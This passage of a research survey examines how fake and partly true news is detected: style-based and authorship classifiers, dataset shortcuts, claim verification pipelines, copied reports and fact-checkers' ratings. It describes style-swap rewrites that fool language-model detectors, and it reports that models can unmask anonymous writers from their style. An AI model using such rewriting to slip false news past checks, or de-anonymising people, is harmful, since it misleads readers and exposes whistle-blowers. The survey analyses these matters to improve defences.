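Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested the theory in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* by having one model write both the true and the false text. (Stylometry is the statistical study of writing style.) The model was Grover, which other researchers had trained on news and equipped with a classifier that recognises machine-written articles. Schuster and colleagues retrained the classifier on examples of each task, which gave it an advantage over a detector facing text from a model it had not been trained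 to detect.

In the first test, Grover answered questions about CNN articles, and each answer extended the article. The researchers discarded the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. They also removed the sentence in the article that gave the correct answer. When asked who had appealed for dialogue and respect in an article about a grain tax in Argentina, Grover named an opponent of President Cristina Fernandez, but the president herself had made the appeal.

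The second test used *New York Times* articles. The researchers deleted "not" or "no" in some places and inserted the same number elsewhere, so a classifier couldn't succeed by counting negations. They also ran tests in which the classifier only had to tell human from machine writing.

| What the classifier had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True and false answers by Grover | 71% |
| Real articles and copies with two negations changed | 53% |
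| Real articles and copies with six negations changed | 65% |
| Real articles and copies with ten negations changed | 65% |
| Human articles with and without one machine-written sentence at the end | 95% |
| Answers by people and answers by Grover | 83% |

The classifier could detect a single machine-written sentence after 500 words of human text, but it was much worse at classifying such a sentence as true or false. It needed training examples to detect the sentence; without them, its accuracy was 37%, worse than guessing.

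Even the 71% overstates how much an answer's style revealed. An answer counted as false if any part of it was false, so false answers tended to be longer. A simple classifier that used only length reached 56%, and the main classifier's accuracy fell to 62% on false answers of up to ten words. In the negation test, going from six changes to ten led the classifier to make fewer positive predictions but didn't make it more accurate. Its recall fell from 65% to 47%, and its false positive rate (calculated from the other figures) fell from about 33% to 17%.

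Schuster and colleagues also gave people about 100 examples from each test. One volunteer judged Grover's answers without outside sources and reached an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the classifier's 0.71. A second volunteer, who could consult sources, reached 0.84. With only one person in each condition, differences between the volunteers may explain some of that gap, but one would also expect a gap if the classifier and the first volunteer were limited by a lack of evidence.

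In the negation test, people scored 0.74 on articles with two changes. They recognised 91% of the real articles but only 59% of the altered ones, even though the researchers had highlighted the negations. In 40% of the cases people got wrong, the added negation hadn't changed the meaning.

Grover is now very old, and a current model would catch some of these changes because it has more information about the events, not because of their writing style.

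### How a classifier reaches 99% accuracy

Classifiers that read only the text have nevertheless scored above 99% accuracy, usually because the true and false articles in a collection come from different publishers. In the widely used "Fake and Real News" collection, all 21,417 real articles come from Reuters, and the 23,481 fake ones come from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* tests how much of the high score depends on this difference.

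A classifier given only each article's subject label classified every article correctly, because the real and fake articles have no subject labels in common. About 19% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training material, so a classifier could memorize them. Yet removing the labels, the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 score of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.994 to 0.981.

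The remaining differences were in house style. The word "said" and the names of weekdays pointed to Reuters, while "video" and "featured image" pointed to the other sites. These differences were not confined to a few words, since the classifier still scored 0.926 after the 1,000 most informative words were removed. Training on 543 articles was enough for a score of 0.933.

The weakness appeared when the classifiers were tested on topics they had not been trained on. The best of the simple classifiers caught 95% of the fake articles and wrongly flagged about 5% of the real ones. DistilBERT, a larger language model, caught nearly all the fakes but also flagged about 77% of the real articles. It had done better than the simple classifiers on familiar topics, scoring 0.9995 on held-out articles, so that test missed the problem. The more capable model had apparently just learned the publishers'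 habits more thoroughly.

The classifiers' AUC-ROC was between 54% and 57% on LIAR, a separate collection of short political statements checked by PolitiFact. None was as accurate as a program that always answered "real". The LIAR statements average 18 words, compared with 415 for the news articles, so the difference in length probably explains part of the failure.

Such a collection contains no true and false articles from the same publisher, so a rule that recognises Reuters fits the labels as well as a rule that recognises truth, and is far easier for a classifier to learn. The Reuters rule would still label a Reuters report as true if it gave the wrong number of corroded piers. The tests with Grover avoided this problem because the same writer produced both the true and the false answers.

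### When true and false news swap styles

If a classifier has learned how publishers write, changing an article's style should change how the classifier labels it, even when the facts stay the same. *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* (Wu, Guo and Hooi, 2023) tested 13 detectors by using GPT-3.5 to rewrite real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and fake articles in the style of CNN. The table gives F1 scores for two of the three article collections: PolitiFact, which covers political news, and LUN, which combines reliable news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda.

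| Detector | PolitiFact, original | PolitiFact, swapped | LUN, original | LUN, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 87.4% | 76.2% | 82.1% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | 42.1% | 80.0% | 59.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.2% | 33.2% | 71.0% | 32.6% |
| SheepDog | 88.4% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 85.6% |

RoBERTa lost almost 30 points on LUN but only three on the celebrity news in GossipCop. LUN's satire, hoaxes and propaganda have distinctive styles, so a classifier trained on them is more likely to rely on style.

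Much of the drop in detection performance after the style swap seems to have come from making true news look disreputable, though Wu and colleagues emphasise the danger of fake news that looks respectable. RoBERTa's score on LUN rose from 52% to 68% when the real articles imitated *The Sun*, a British tabloid, instead of the *National Enquirer*. It rose by only one point when the fake articles imitated *The New York Times* instead of CNN.

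The researchers propose a defence called SheepDog. It is trained on each article in its original form, in a sober rewrite and in a sensational one, and is penalised if its verdict on either rewrite differs from its verdict on the original. It also learns to name faults in the content, such as a lack of credible sources. Nearly all the benefit comes from the rewrites. Without them, the score on the swapped LUN articles fell from 86% to 53%, whereas without the named faults it fell only to 85%.

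This makes SheepDog much harder to mislead with style. But its only input is still the article, so it lacks any outside facts needed to show that a claim is false.

In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) gave the same collections to three small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. These models process text in a series of 28 or 32 layers, and the researchers read off each model's provisional verdict and confidence after every layer.

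To check whether the confidence was justified, they sorted the verdicts into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with its accuracy. A group with 90% confidence and 60% accuracy has a gap of 0.3. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size.

On the original articles, the models formed a verdict in the upper layers, became overconfident, and then lowered their confidence in the last few layers. Llama classified 87% of the LUN articles correctly, with a calibration error of only 0.016. When the articles' styles were swapped, the late correction failed. Llama's accuracy fell to about 49%, averaged over four versions of the swap, but its confidence stayed high and its calibration error rose by 0.32. A newsroom that sent only the uncertain verdicts to a human editor would miss many of the mistakes.

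In the most damaging version of the swap, every model did worse than guessing on every collection, with accuracy between 31% and 41%. Accuracy could fall below chance because the swap changed both halves of the test. A detector that judged by style alone and was right 87% of the time would be right only 13% of the time after a perfect swap. Llama scored 37%, so either it also used the content or the rewriting didn't completely change the style.

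Singh and colleagues then looked separately at sober and sensational rewrites of both true and false articles. Sober rewrites changed the calibration error by at most 0.10. Sensational ones raised it by 0.22 to 0.40 and cut accuracy to between 58% and 83% of its original level, probably because the alarmist tone made all the articles look fake. Sensational wording therefore led these models to doubt true news more than sober wording led them to accept false news.

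The researchers caution that GPT-3.5 wrote all the rewrites, and its sensational prose may be unusually uniform. They also note that strange text might make the models worse at any task, such as naming an article's topic, but nobody has tested this.

Newer and larger models seem to depend less on style. Lai had 50 real entertainment articles rewritten as conventional hard news. If the gossipy tone had caused the false alarms, the rewriting should have reduced them. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged five articles both before and after, while GPT-5.2's false alarms rose from 11 to 16. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few errors on either version. The sample is small, but the results suggest that style does not explain all of these models' errors.

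### Recognising a machine's writing

Recognising AI authorship used to be unreliable, but the best detectors now do it very well. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models on 36,427 documents, including news, essays, fiction and academic writing, showing them one text at a time without web access. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none.

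The improvement is recent. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o from 2024 identified who had written the prose with 55% accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so with 94% accuracy.

AI involvement is harder to detect in texts of mixed authorship. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the text, Fable 5.2 detected the model's involvement in 81% of cases. Some of these edits were very light, with a median of 2% of the words changed in one group, and it is debatable whether such texts should count as AI-written.

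In the reverse case, people wrote one set of short stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 correctly classified all of the prose as human and identified the ideas as machine-generated in 98% of cases. This result may not carry over from short stories to news, where a false idea can be as small as one number.

Smaller detectors can be far worse. Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, trained small classifiers and tested them on news texts of about 150 words, with the AI versions written in the style of a local reporter. One classifier caught 46% of the AI texts and flagged almost no human ones. Another caught nearly all the AI texts but also flagged 43% of the human ones. A third, trained on more varied material, caught 48% of the AI texts and flagged almost no human ones. Formal human prose, such as Wikipedia's, was particularly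 likely to look machine-written. A council's official notice about the Mill Road bridge might be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

### Honest newsrooms use AI too

Even a perfect test of authorship would only show who wrote a text, and AI text is now too common for authorship to be strong evidence of whether a text is true. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of web pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share ranged from about 12% on the most prominent sites to 27% on the least connected ones, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Before 2022, the overall share was close to zero.

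The most detailed figures for newspapers are from the summer of 2025. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers through an earlier version of Pangram. It labelled 5.2% as AI-written and another 4% as mixed human and AI writing. The combined share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Weather reports, which are commonly automated, had the highest share. The figures are more than a year old, and current use could well be higher.

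Readers seldom know when AI was used to write an article. In a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, 193 included no disclosure of AI use. Nondisclosure is therefore common practice and does not by itself indicate bad intent.

Authorship gives some indication of accuracy. Russell and colleagues checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 100 that it had labelled human. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the AI articles and 5 of the human ones. An editor could reasonably check articles labelled AI-written more closely.

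As a test of truth, though, the label performs poorly. Suppose that 1,000 newspaper articles have the same proportions as the survey, leaving aside those of mixed authorship. About 52 are AI-written, and 21 of those contain a hallucinated claim. About 909 are human-written, and 45 of those contain one. A detector that treated every AI-written article as false would have a recall of

21 ÷ (21 + 45) ≈ 32%

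so it would miss two-thirds of the faulty articles. It would also be wrong about 31 of the 52 articles it flagged. The weaker signal wins on volume here, because people still wrote most of the news.

Most of these errors were probably accidental, and deliberate distortion is even less tied to machine authorship. An Alden newspaper might use a language model to summarize the council's minutes accurately, and a good authorship detector would flag the summary. A campaigner could change "two" to "ten" in a human reporter's story, and the same detector would not flag it. The detector would probably flag nearly all of MANYFAKE, because language models wrote it, and so outperform every model that tried to judge whether the articles were true. But it would flag true articles just as often if the same language models had written them.

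A single label for a whole article can also hide who wrote the important part. Pangram labeled one article in the newspaper survey human-written, but it contained a quotation that looked AI-generated and had probably reached the reporter that way. The speaker may have approved every word. Knowing who or what wrote the quotation doesn't establish whether the speaker said it or whether it is true.

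### What authorship can still reveal

Evidence of authorship is most useful for investigating a publisher, because an investigator can compare many articles at once. Schuster and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that, with enough examples, a classifier can learn to recognise a malicious author or outlet. The classifier may stop working if honest writers use the same language model as malicious ones.

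Pangram labelled every article from an outlet called *Argonaut* as AI-written. Russell and colleagues looked into the site, found no information about any of its reporters, and concluded that the whole newspaper was AI-generated. One flagged article would have been weak grounds for suspicion. An outlet with no human prose and no traceable staff is suspect, but that doesn't show whether its articles are accurate.

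Checking many articles also makes chance errors matter less. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human-written articles at random, the chance that it would flag all 20 articles from a human-written site would be 0.05²⁰, effectively zero. In practice, the errors wouldn't be random, since a site's formal house style could trigger the same mistake in every article. The calculation also wouldn't distinguish a propaganda site from a legitimate one that openly automates its weather reports.

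Identifying which company's model wrote the articles can provide further evidence that sites are connected. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right company for 99.8% of texts by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models. If dozens of supposedly independent local news sites began using the same company's model in the same week, that would be a reason to check whether they shared an owner. It would be weak evidence by itself, because millions of people use these models.

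The method works less well where investigators may need it most. For models from eight other companies, Fable 5.2 named the right one only 35% of the time, and it attributed most texts by the Chinese model Kimi K3 to Claude. It also rarely identified the exact version of a recent model, and the tests did not cover altered copies of open models, like those CopyCop's operators very likely used.

Models can sometimes identify human writers too. Fable 5.2 named the account behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, but it rarely succeeded with people who had published little. Identifying writers this way could help link a propagandist's articles to a public account, but it could also expose a council employee who wrote anonymously about a real fault in a bridge.

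Writing style can also point to the wrong person. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the usernames of Reddit users and the forum, had it imitate those users, and then asked the same model who had written the results. The model knew 166 of the users well and had recognised them from their real comments. For 74 of these, it attributed at least one of two imitations to the real user. An investigator who finds a familiar style on a suspicious site therefore needs other evidence, such as payment records or shared servers, before naming anyone.

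## Checking an article claim by claim

An inspection report can show whether two or ten of the piers in Alden are corroded, but the article's style can't. Automated fact-checkers that use outside evidence usually split an article into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, search for evidence, judge each claim against that evidence, and combine the verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes this approach as typical for long texts, but notes that researchers rarely specify how to split the text and judge the claims.

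### Splitting the text and restoring references

The invented story about Helen Marsh might yield the claim "She had warned about the piers in October". Nobody can look this up until a program replaces "she" with Marsh's name and adds the name of the bridge. Even then, the claim may be too vague to check. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *SoK*, a survey of 121 works on formal methods, which produce results that a second program can check, such as proofs. Their example is the claim that unemployment in Cyprus fell by 10% during 2025. Filling in names doesn't settle which population, measure or version of the data this claim refers to.

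Fact mismatch often goes undetected at this stage because splitting an article removes the links between its claims. That is why FactScore did no better than chance on the reordered stories in MontageLie. Restoring references can also remove an ambiguity that misleads readers. Suppose the Alden story describes the fatal collapse elsewhere, then the closure, and then says engineers had warned for years about "the bridge". Many readers would assume this meant Mill Road. If the warnings were about the bridge that fell, a program that restores the reference correctly will confirm the claim even though the story misleads those readers.

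Checking claim by claim can miss a minor misrepresentation if the altered detail is never extracted as a separate claim. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, present a system that asks a model for the key claims in a news summary and keeps at most ten. Their summaries usually contain three to seven claims, so the limit rarely matters there, but it would leave half of a 20-claim article unchecked. A program can also fail to split a sentence into separate claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that models often left a complex statement whole and accepted it on partial evidence. For example, a sentence about both the Alden vote and the ten piers could pass because the minutes confirm the vote.

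The evidence on whether splitting helps is mixed. In *QuanTemp* (2024), a test on real claims containing numbers, splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, although some errors came from splitting claims too finely or not enough. In *MiniCheck* (2024), it made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on smaller checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), it made the checking of numerical claims worse, mainly because some sub-questions drew the model away from the central fact. That system already produced several lines of reasoning for each claim, so it had less to gain from splitting.

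*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. The researchers split 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked the sentences in news reports that were relevant to each part, and a language model then judged the whole rumours. Splitting helped only when each part came with its own evidence. When the researchers repeated all the evidence after every part, splitting did not improve the results and often made them worse. In the main test, the model also received the correct verdict on each part. This was a best case, because a working checker has to find the relevant sentences and reach those verdicts itself.

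### Searching for evidence

Contextual fabrication causes the most trouble at the search stage, because a search for Marsh's dismissal would find no evidence for or against it. Kekatos and colleagues note that checkers routinely confuse a lack of proof with proof that a claim is false. A checker that accepts unsupported claims will accept the story about Marsh, while one that rejects them will also reject a true report that only one newspaper has published.

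Minor misrepresentation can go undetected because the search may confirm the event without covering the altered detail, as with the rewritten NBC News items. Kekatos and colleagues point out that even sound reasoning is of little use if the search systematically misses contrary evidence. Nobody can guarantee a complete search of the web, so they suggest that a checker should name a limited set of sources and a cut-off date, and that a second program should verify that the checker considered every relevant document within those limits. For Alden, the set could be all council documents published before the article.

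### When reprints look like confirmation

A search can also return the falsehood itself. Quelle and Bovet (2023) observe in *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* that checking a claim against search results implicitly assumes the results are trustworthy. Xie and Ni's system treats agreement between several sources as a sign of reliability, but those sources may all repeat the same error. If a news agency wrongly reported ten corroded piers and eleven websites reprinted the story, a search could find eleven articles with the wrong number and only one inspection report with the right one.

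Independent reports of a claim are stronger evidence than copies of one report. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and an outlet is three times as likely to report it if it is true. One report raises the chance that it is true to 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. Three independent reports raise it to 27/(27 + 1), or about 96%, while three copies of the same report should leave it at 75%.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested whether language models make this distinction. They first measured how common copying is, using 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019. A program found a near-copy at another outlet for 18.9% of them. The true share is probably higher, because these articles were only about 28% of the collection, so many matching articles were missing. Of 150 sampled matches, 123 were real cases of copying or shared material,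 mostly news agency stories, articles shared by newspapers with the same owner, and syndicated content. The other 27 shared only standard text, such as login pages.

The researchers then showed reports from invented outlets about invented people to four models and asked them whether the claims were true. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three differently worded reports |
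|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The models had no information about the invented people, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates as false ones. Accepting a single report is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but three copies of it should not have made the claim more credible. The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation even when a note said that they all came from one wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated the note as a warning. With the note, it rejected every claim, true or false, although it had accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report without a note.

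A more reliable remedy was to group the copies and show the model only one report from each group. When the researchers tested this by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles, the grouping cut the share of copied false claims that phi4 accepted from 57% to 9% and lowered its acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 percentage points. The 9% makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers grouped the copies with the same program they had used to find the copied articles.

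Comparing wording doesn't identify copies that a language model has rewritten, like much of the news on CopyCop's websites. To detect these copies, Metales and colleagues checked whether the later report contained new names, numbers or quotations, and phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from 67% to 14%. This method recognised only 17% of ordinary news reports that shared a source with an earlier one, perhaps because journalists usually add details. It also had no effect when two outlets coordinated on the same falsehood without copying each other.

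### What web search and a database add

The fourth step is to judge each claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 6,137 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and 2024. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer that it didn't have enough information. Some models could reason before answering, some could search the web, and all were tested with and without a database of summarised PolitiFact articles. The table shows the macro-F1 scores of three models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

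| Model | Alone | Web search | Database | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

Reasoning raised the score by only 0.06 on average and lowered it for one of the Gemini models. Web search helped the GPT models a lot, but Gemini almost never cited a web page and did slightly worse with search. The database helped most, with an average improvement of 233% across all models and settings.

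Each summary in the database included PolitiFact's verdict, so the test doesn't show that the models could check a new claim equally well. For 98% of the claims, the right summary was among the six that the model received, so a high score mostly required finding the published verdict and repeating it. The same is partly true of web search, since GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in 46% of its answers. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that lack of access to the right information limits the models more than their reasoning does. They may be right, but this test can't establish that, because the summaries gave the models the verdict along with the evidence.

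Like a model's memory of fact-checks, a database of old verdicts could even make fact distortion harder to detect, because a fact-checker may have confirmed the article's central claim.

The middle ratings are the closest to mixed-truth text. "Half true" covers claims that are partly accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. GPT-4o with search and the database correctly rated 97% of the half-true claims and 93% of the mostly false ones. The weakest system, Llama 3.2 3B on its own, correctly rated almost none of the half-true claims.

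In an earlier test, Quelle and Bovet removed fact-checking sites from the search results to make the answer harder to look up. They used 3,000 PolitiFact claims, 500 for each rating. With Google search, GPT-4 gave the exact rating for 61% of the mostly true claims, 41% of the mostly false ones and fewer than 4% of the half-true ones. When the six ratings were combined into true and false, it classified 67% of the half-true claims correctly. GPT-4 is now very old, and a current model would probably do better. Even so, the gap between 4% and 97% is probably due in large part to whether the model could find PolitiFact's verdict.

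Half-truths are difficult to check partly because the missing fact may not contradict the claim. Singamsetty, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Beware of deception*, give the example of a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census. The claim left out that the government would supply them. The researchers trained a classifier to sort PolitiFact claims into true, half-true and false, and gave it extracts from PolitiFact's explanations. It made 239 errors on 1,283 claims. Two of these confused true with false, and the other 237 involved the half-true category.

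Models also need to detect when they have too little evidence. In DeVerna and colleagues' test, models often gave a rating even when the database search had failed to find the right summary. If a model did this with Marsh's dismissal, its rating would be a guess.

### Recalculating financial figures

Checking works best when a claim is a number and an official record contains everything needed to calculate it. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) presents a system that checks answers about American company accounts. Companies file these accounts with machine-readable labels that identify each figure, its period and its unit. The system uses a language model to work out which figures a question requires, but takes the values from the filing and the formula from the question, the filing or a list of standard definitions. A program called Z3 then tests whether the answer fits those values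 and that formula.

For example, Apple's operating expenses in its 2025 financial year were $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, a total of $62,151 million. VeriFin would accept an answer within half a million dollars of this total, to allow for rounding. It would reject $57,467 million, a plausible mistake because it is the correct total for the previous year. If VeriFin can't find a figure or establish the formula, it gives no verdict.

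Kekatos and colleagues write that VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, but 600 is the total number of questions in the test. In the comparison they refer to, 92 of the answers that received a verdict were wrong. VeriFin rejected all 92, while the other checkers accepted between 6 and 92 of them. VeriFin also rejected 46 of the 501 correct answers on which it gave a verdict, about 9%. Some wrongful rejections in the study happened because the system used figures from the wrong year or confused a net value with a gross one.

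VeriFin's advantage over other checkers depends on how many mistakes there are to catch. On answers by Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open model, a language model acting as judge accepted 87 wrong answers and VeriFin accepted none. VeriFin also accepted more of the correct answers, 304 compared with 166. GPT-5.5 made three mistakes in 600 answers, and no other checker accepted more than one of them.

The test also suited VeriFin because Hall and colleagues built the questions from calculations declared in the filings, which VeriFin can use directly. On 67 questions from another collection, VeriFin gave no verdict on 20 of GPT-5.5's answers, but it still accepted no answer known to be wrong.

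This method could catch many minor misrepresentations in financial news. It would be harder to use in Alden, where the number of corroded piers may appear only in the text of an inspection report. A language model would have to translate that text into a formula, and Kekatos and colleagues warn that Z3 can guarantee only that the formula is consistent. If the translation is wrong, the system can produce a convincing proof of the wrong claim.

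### True claims that mislead

Even a perfect check of every claim would miss false conclusions that readers draw for themselves. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, give the example of a sentence saying that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her. Most readers assume that the fight came first and contributed to the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them, but a checker that follows formal logic will accept it because both halves are true and their order makes no logical difference.

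A claim can follow strictly from the evidence and still mislead. Suppose the evidence shows that tariffs on France will rise by 10%. A checker can then confirm that tariffs on "either France or some other European countries" will rise by 10%, because "A or B" is true whenever A is. A reader would conclude that other countries might face the increase, which the evidence doesn't support. Kekatos and colleagues accept this as a limit of the methods they survey, though they consider it less serious for arithmetic.

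Chan and colleagues propose having a language model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, so that the checker can test those too. For the story that pairs the Alden closure with a fatal collapse, the list might include "the Mill Road bridge was about to collapse", which the inspection report wouldn't support. Yi's results suggest that current models can identify such conclusions well, since Claude Fable 5 almost always identified the one that a misleading message invited.

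The proposal is untested, and its scoring method has a weakness. The score is the share of listed conclusions that the checker can verify. One unsupported conclusion would lower the score to 80% if the model listed five conclusions, but only to 95% if it listed twenty. Listing many harmless conclusions could therefore obscure an important unsupported one.

### Combining the verdicts

At the last step, many true claims can outweigh a false one. Under a majority vote, the Alden report with one wrong detail would pass by eight votes to one. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a stricter rule for claims with several parts. The whole claim counts as refuted if the evidence refutes any part, and as uncertain if the evidence refutes no part but leaves at least one uncertain.

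A majority vote would fail on the real rumours that Akhter and colleagues collected, because a false rumour had at most 1.2 false parts on average, out of about three. About 20% of the rumours were false (about 81), but only 8% of the parts across all the rumours were (about 97). Akhter and colleagues also found that marking a part as unverified harmed the final verdict much less than labelling it wrongly.

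The strict rule becomes a problem when an article contains many claims. As an illustration, suppose an article has 20 claims. The checker flags a false claim 90% of the time and wrongly flags a true one 5% of the time, and its errors are independent. If one flag is enough to condemn an article, the chance of condemning a wholly true one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Requiring more flags protects true articles but catches fewer of the articles with a single false claim.

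| Flags needed | Wholly true articles condemned | Articles with one false claim caught | Articles with 20 false claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 26% | 58% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 23% | Nearly 100% |

The 7.5% is what remains after subtracting the chances of no flags, one flag and two flags:

1 − (0.3585 + 0.3774 + 0.1887) ≈ 7.5%

If one claim is false, the checker has about a 23% chance of reaching three flags. It can catch the false claim and wrongly flag at least two of the 19 true ones (0.9 × 0.245), or miss the false claim and wrongly flag at least three true ones (0.1 × 0.067). The three-flag rule therefore catches an article with a single minor misrepresentation only when the checker also wrongly flags at least two true claims.

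A claim-by-claim checker is exactly as likely to flag a fact mismatch made up of 20 true claims as it is to flag an honest article. A contextual fabrication usually adds several false claims, so it should be easier to catch, but only if the checker can refute those claims or flags claims that lack evidence.

The assumed 5% is in line with reported results. VeriFin wrongly rejected about 9% of correct answers in one comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no support for about 4% of the claims in real news articles when Huang and colleagues had it search the web. To wrongly reject no more than 5% of wholly true articles under the one-flag rule, the checker could wrongly flag only about 0.26% of true claims, or one in 390.

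The three-flag rule would work better on heavily distorted articles. In Huang and colleagues' test, 17% to 28% of the claims in misleading rewrites had no support. If a checker flagged every unsupported claim, the rule would catch 69% to 95% of rewrites with 20 claims and wrongly reject about 4% of real articles of the same length.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, but real errors tend to occur together. If a search finds nothing about a small-town event, every claim in a true report of it may look unsupported. At the same average error rate, more true articles would then have no flags, but others would have many. The one-flag rule would therefore reject fewer true articles than calculated, while the three-flag rule could reject more.

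A checker could avoid much of the problem by showing an editor the flagged claims instead of rejecting the whole article. Under the same assumptions, it would flag an average of 1.85 claims in an article with one false claim, and about half of those flags would be correct. An editor who looked up each flagged claim and judged it correctly would find the false one nine times out of ten.

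## Why human fact-checkers struggle with partly true stories

A professional fact-checker usually starts with a whole story, rather than the short list of flagged claims that a program gives an editor, and has to choose a claim, find evidence, decide what the story implies and assign a rating. Ballotpedia's *The methodologies of fact-checking* divides the work of three American organisations into similar steps.

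### Choosing a claim and finding evidence

Most stories never reach a fact-checker. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine et al., 2023) describes how American organisations choose which claims to check. PolitiFact asks whether a statement contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading, matters, is likely to spread, and would make an ordinary person wonder if it is true. FactCheck.org looks for claims of national significance and usually stops once a claim appears to be true.

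Fact-checkers would probably not consider the Alden story significant enough to check. The Duke Reporters' Lab, a research centre in North Carolina, reviewed more than 970 fact-checks and found that the vast majority of state and local politicians, including city councillors, had not been checked. Only about 13% of the fact-checks examined more than one claim, so the verdict on a partly true story depends heavily on which claim the checker picks. The claim about "ten of its twelve piers" is alarming enough to attract attention, and the inspection report would quickly disprove it. A false vote count of 6 to 3 would probably not attract attention, and a checker who looked up only the closure would confirm the story.

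A story with fact mismatch contains no false sentence for a fact-checker to pick, so an organisation that stops once it finds the claims are true would go no further. PolitiFact asks whether a statement is misleading, so it would have a reason to continue, but it would have to state the misleading idea itself, such as "the Mill Road bridge was about to collapse". The writer could then object that the story never said this.

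Contextual fabrication is hard to check mainly because evidence may be lacking. A checker may be unable to confirm or refute the dismissal of Helen Marsh, at least at first, and the story could circulate freely in the meantime. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, give a real example of such a delay. In April 2021 Snopes examined a claim that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack, and rated it "unproven". PolitiFact rated it false three days later, citing the Snopes article.

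### One rating for the whole story

Most of these organisations sum up their findings in a single rating, and their scales include middle ratings for partly true claims. Snopes uses "mixture" for claims with substantial amounts of both truth and falsehood. PolitiFact's nearest equivalent is "half true", and the next rating down, "mostly false", covers statements that contain a little truth but leave out critical facts. The Australian Associated Press's fact-checking service has a separate "misleading" rating. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, added a "missing context" label in 2020 for posts that could mislead people without more information.

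The rating "Missing context" suits fact mismatch best because it doesn't require a false statement. "Mixture" suits a story that combines the real vote with an invented engineer, if the checker can show she was invented. But the rating also depends on which claim the checker picked, as the Alden stories show.

| Distortion | Claim the checker picks | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|
| Minor misrepresentation | Inspectors found corrosion in ten piers | False |
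| Minor misrepresentation | The council closed the bridge because of corrosion | True |
| Fact mismatch | Alden closed a bridge, and one elsewhere collapsed | True, or missing context |
| Fact mismatch | The Mill Road bridge was about to collapse | False, or unproven |
| Contextual fabrication | The council dismissed an engineer for her warning | Unproven |

Two careful checkers could therefore give the ten-pier story ratings at opposite ends of the scale. A middle rating would be fairer, but it wouldn't tell readers whether to doubt the vote or the piers. Poynter (2017), the website of an American journalism institute, noted that readers may pay attention only to the rating, and that choosing one is an editorial method rather than a scientific one.

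### Agreement falls in the middle of the scale

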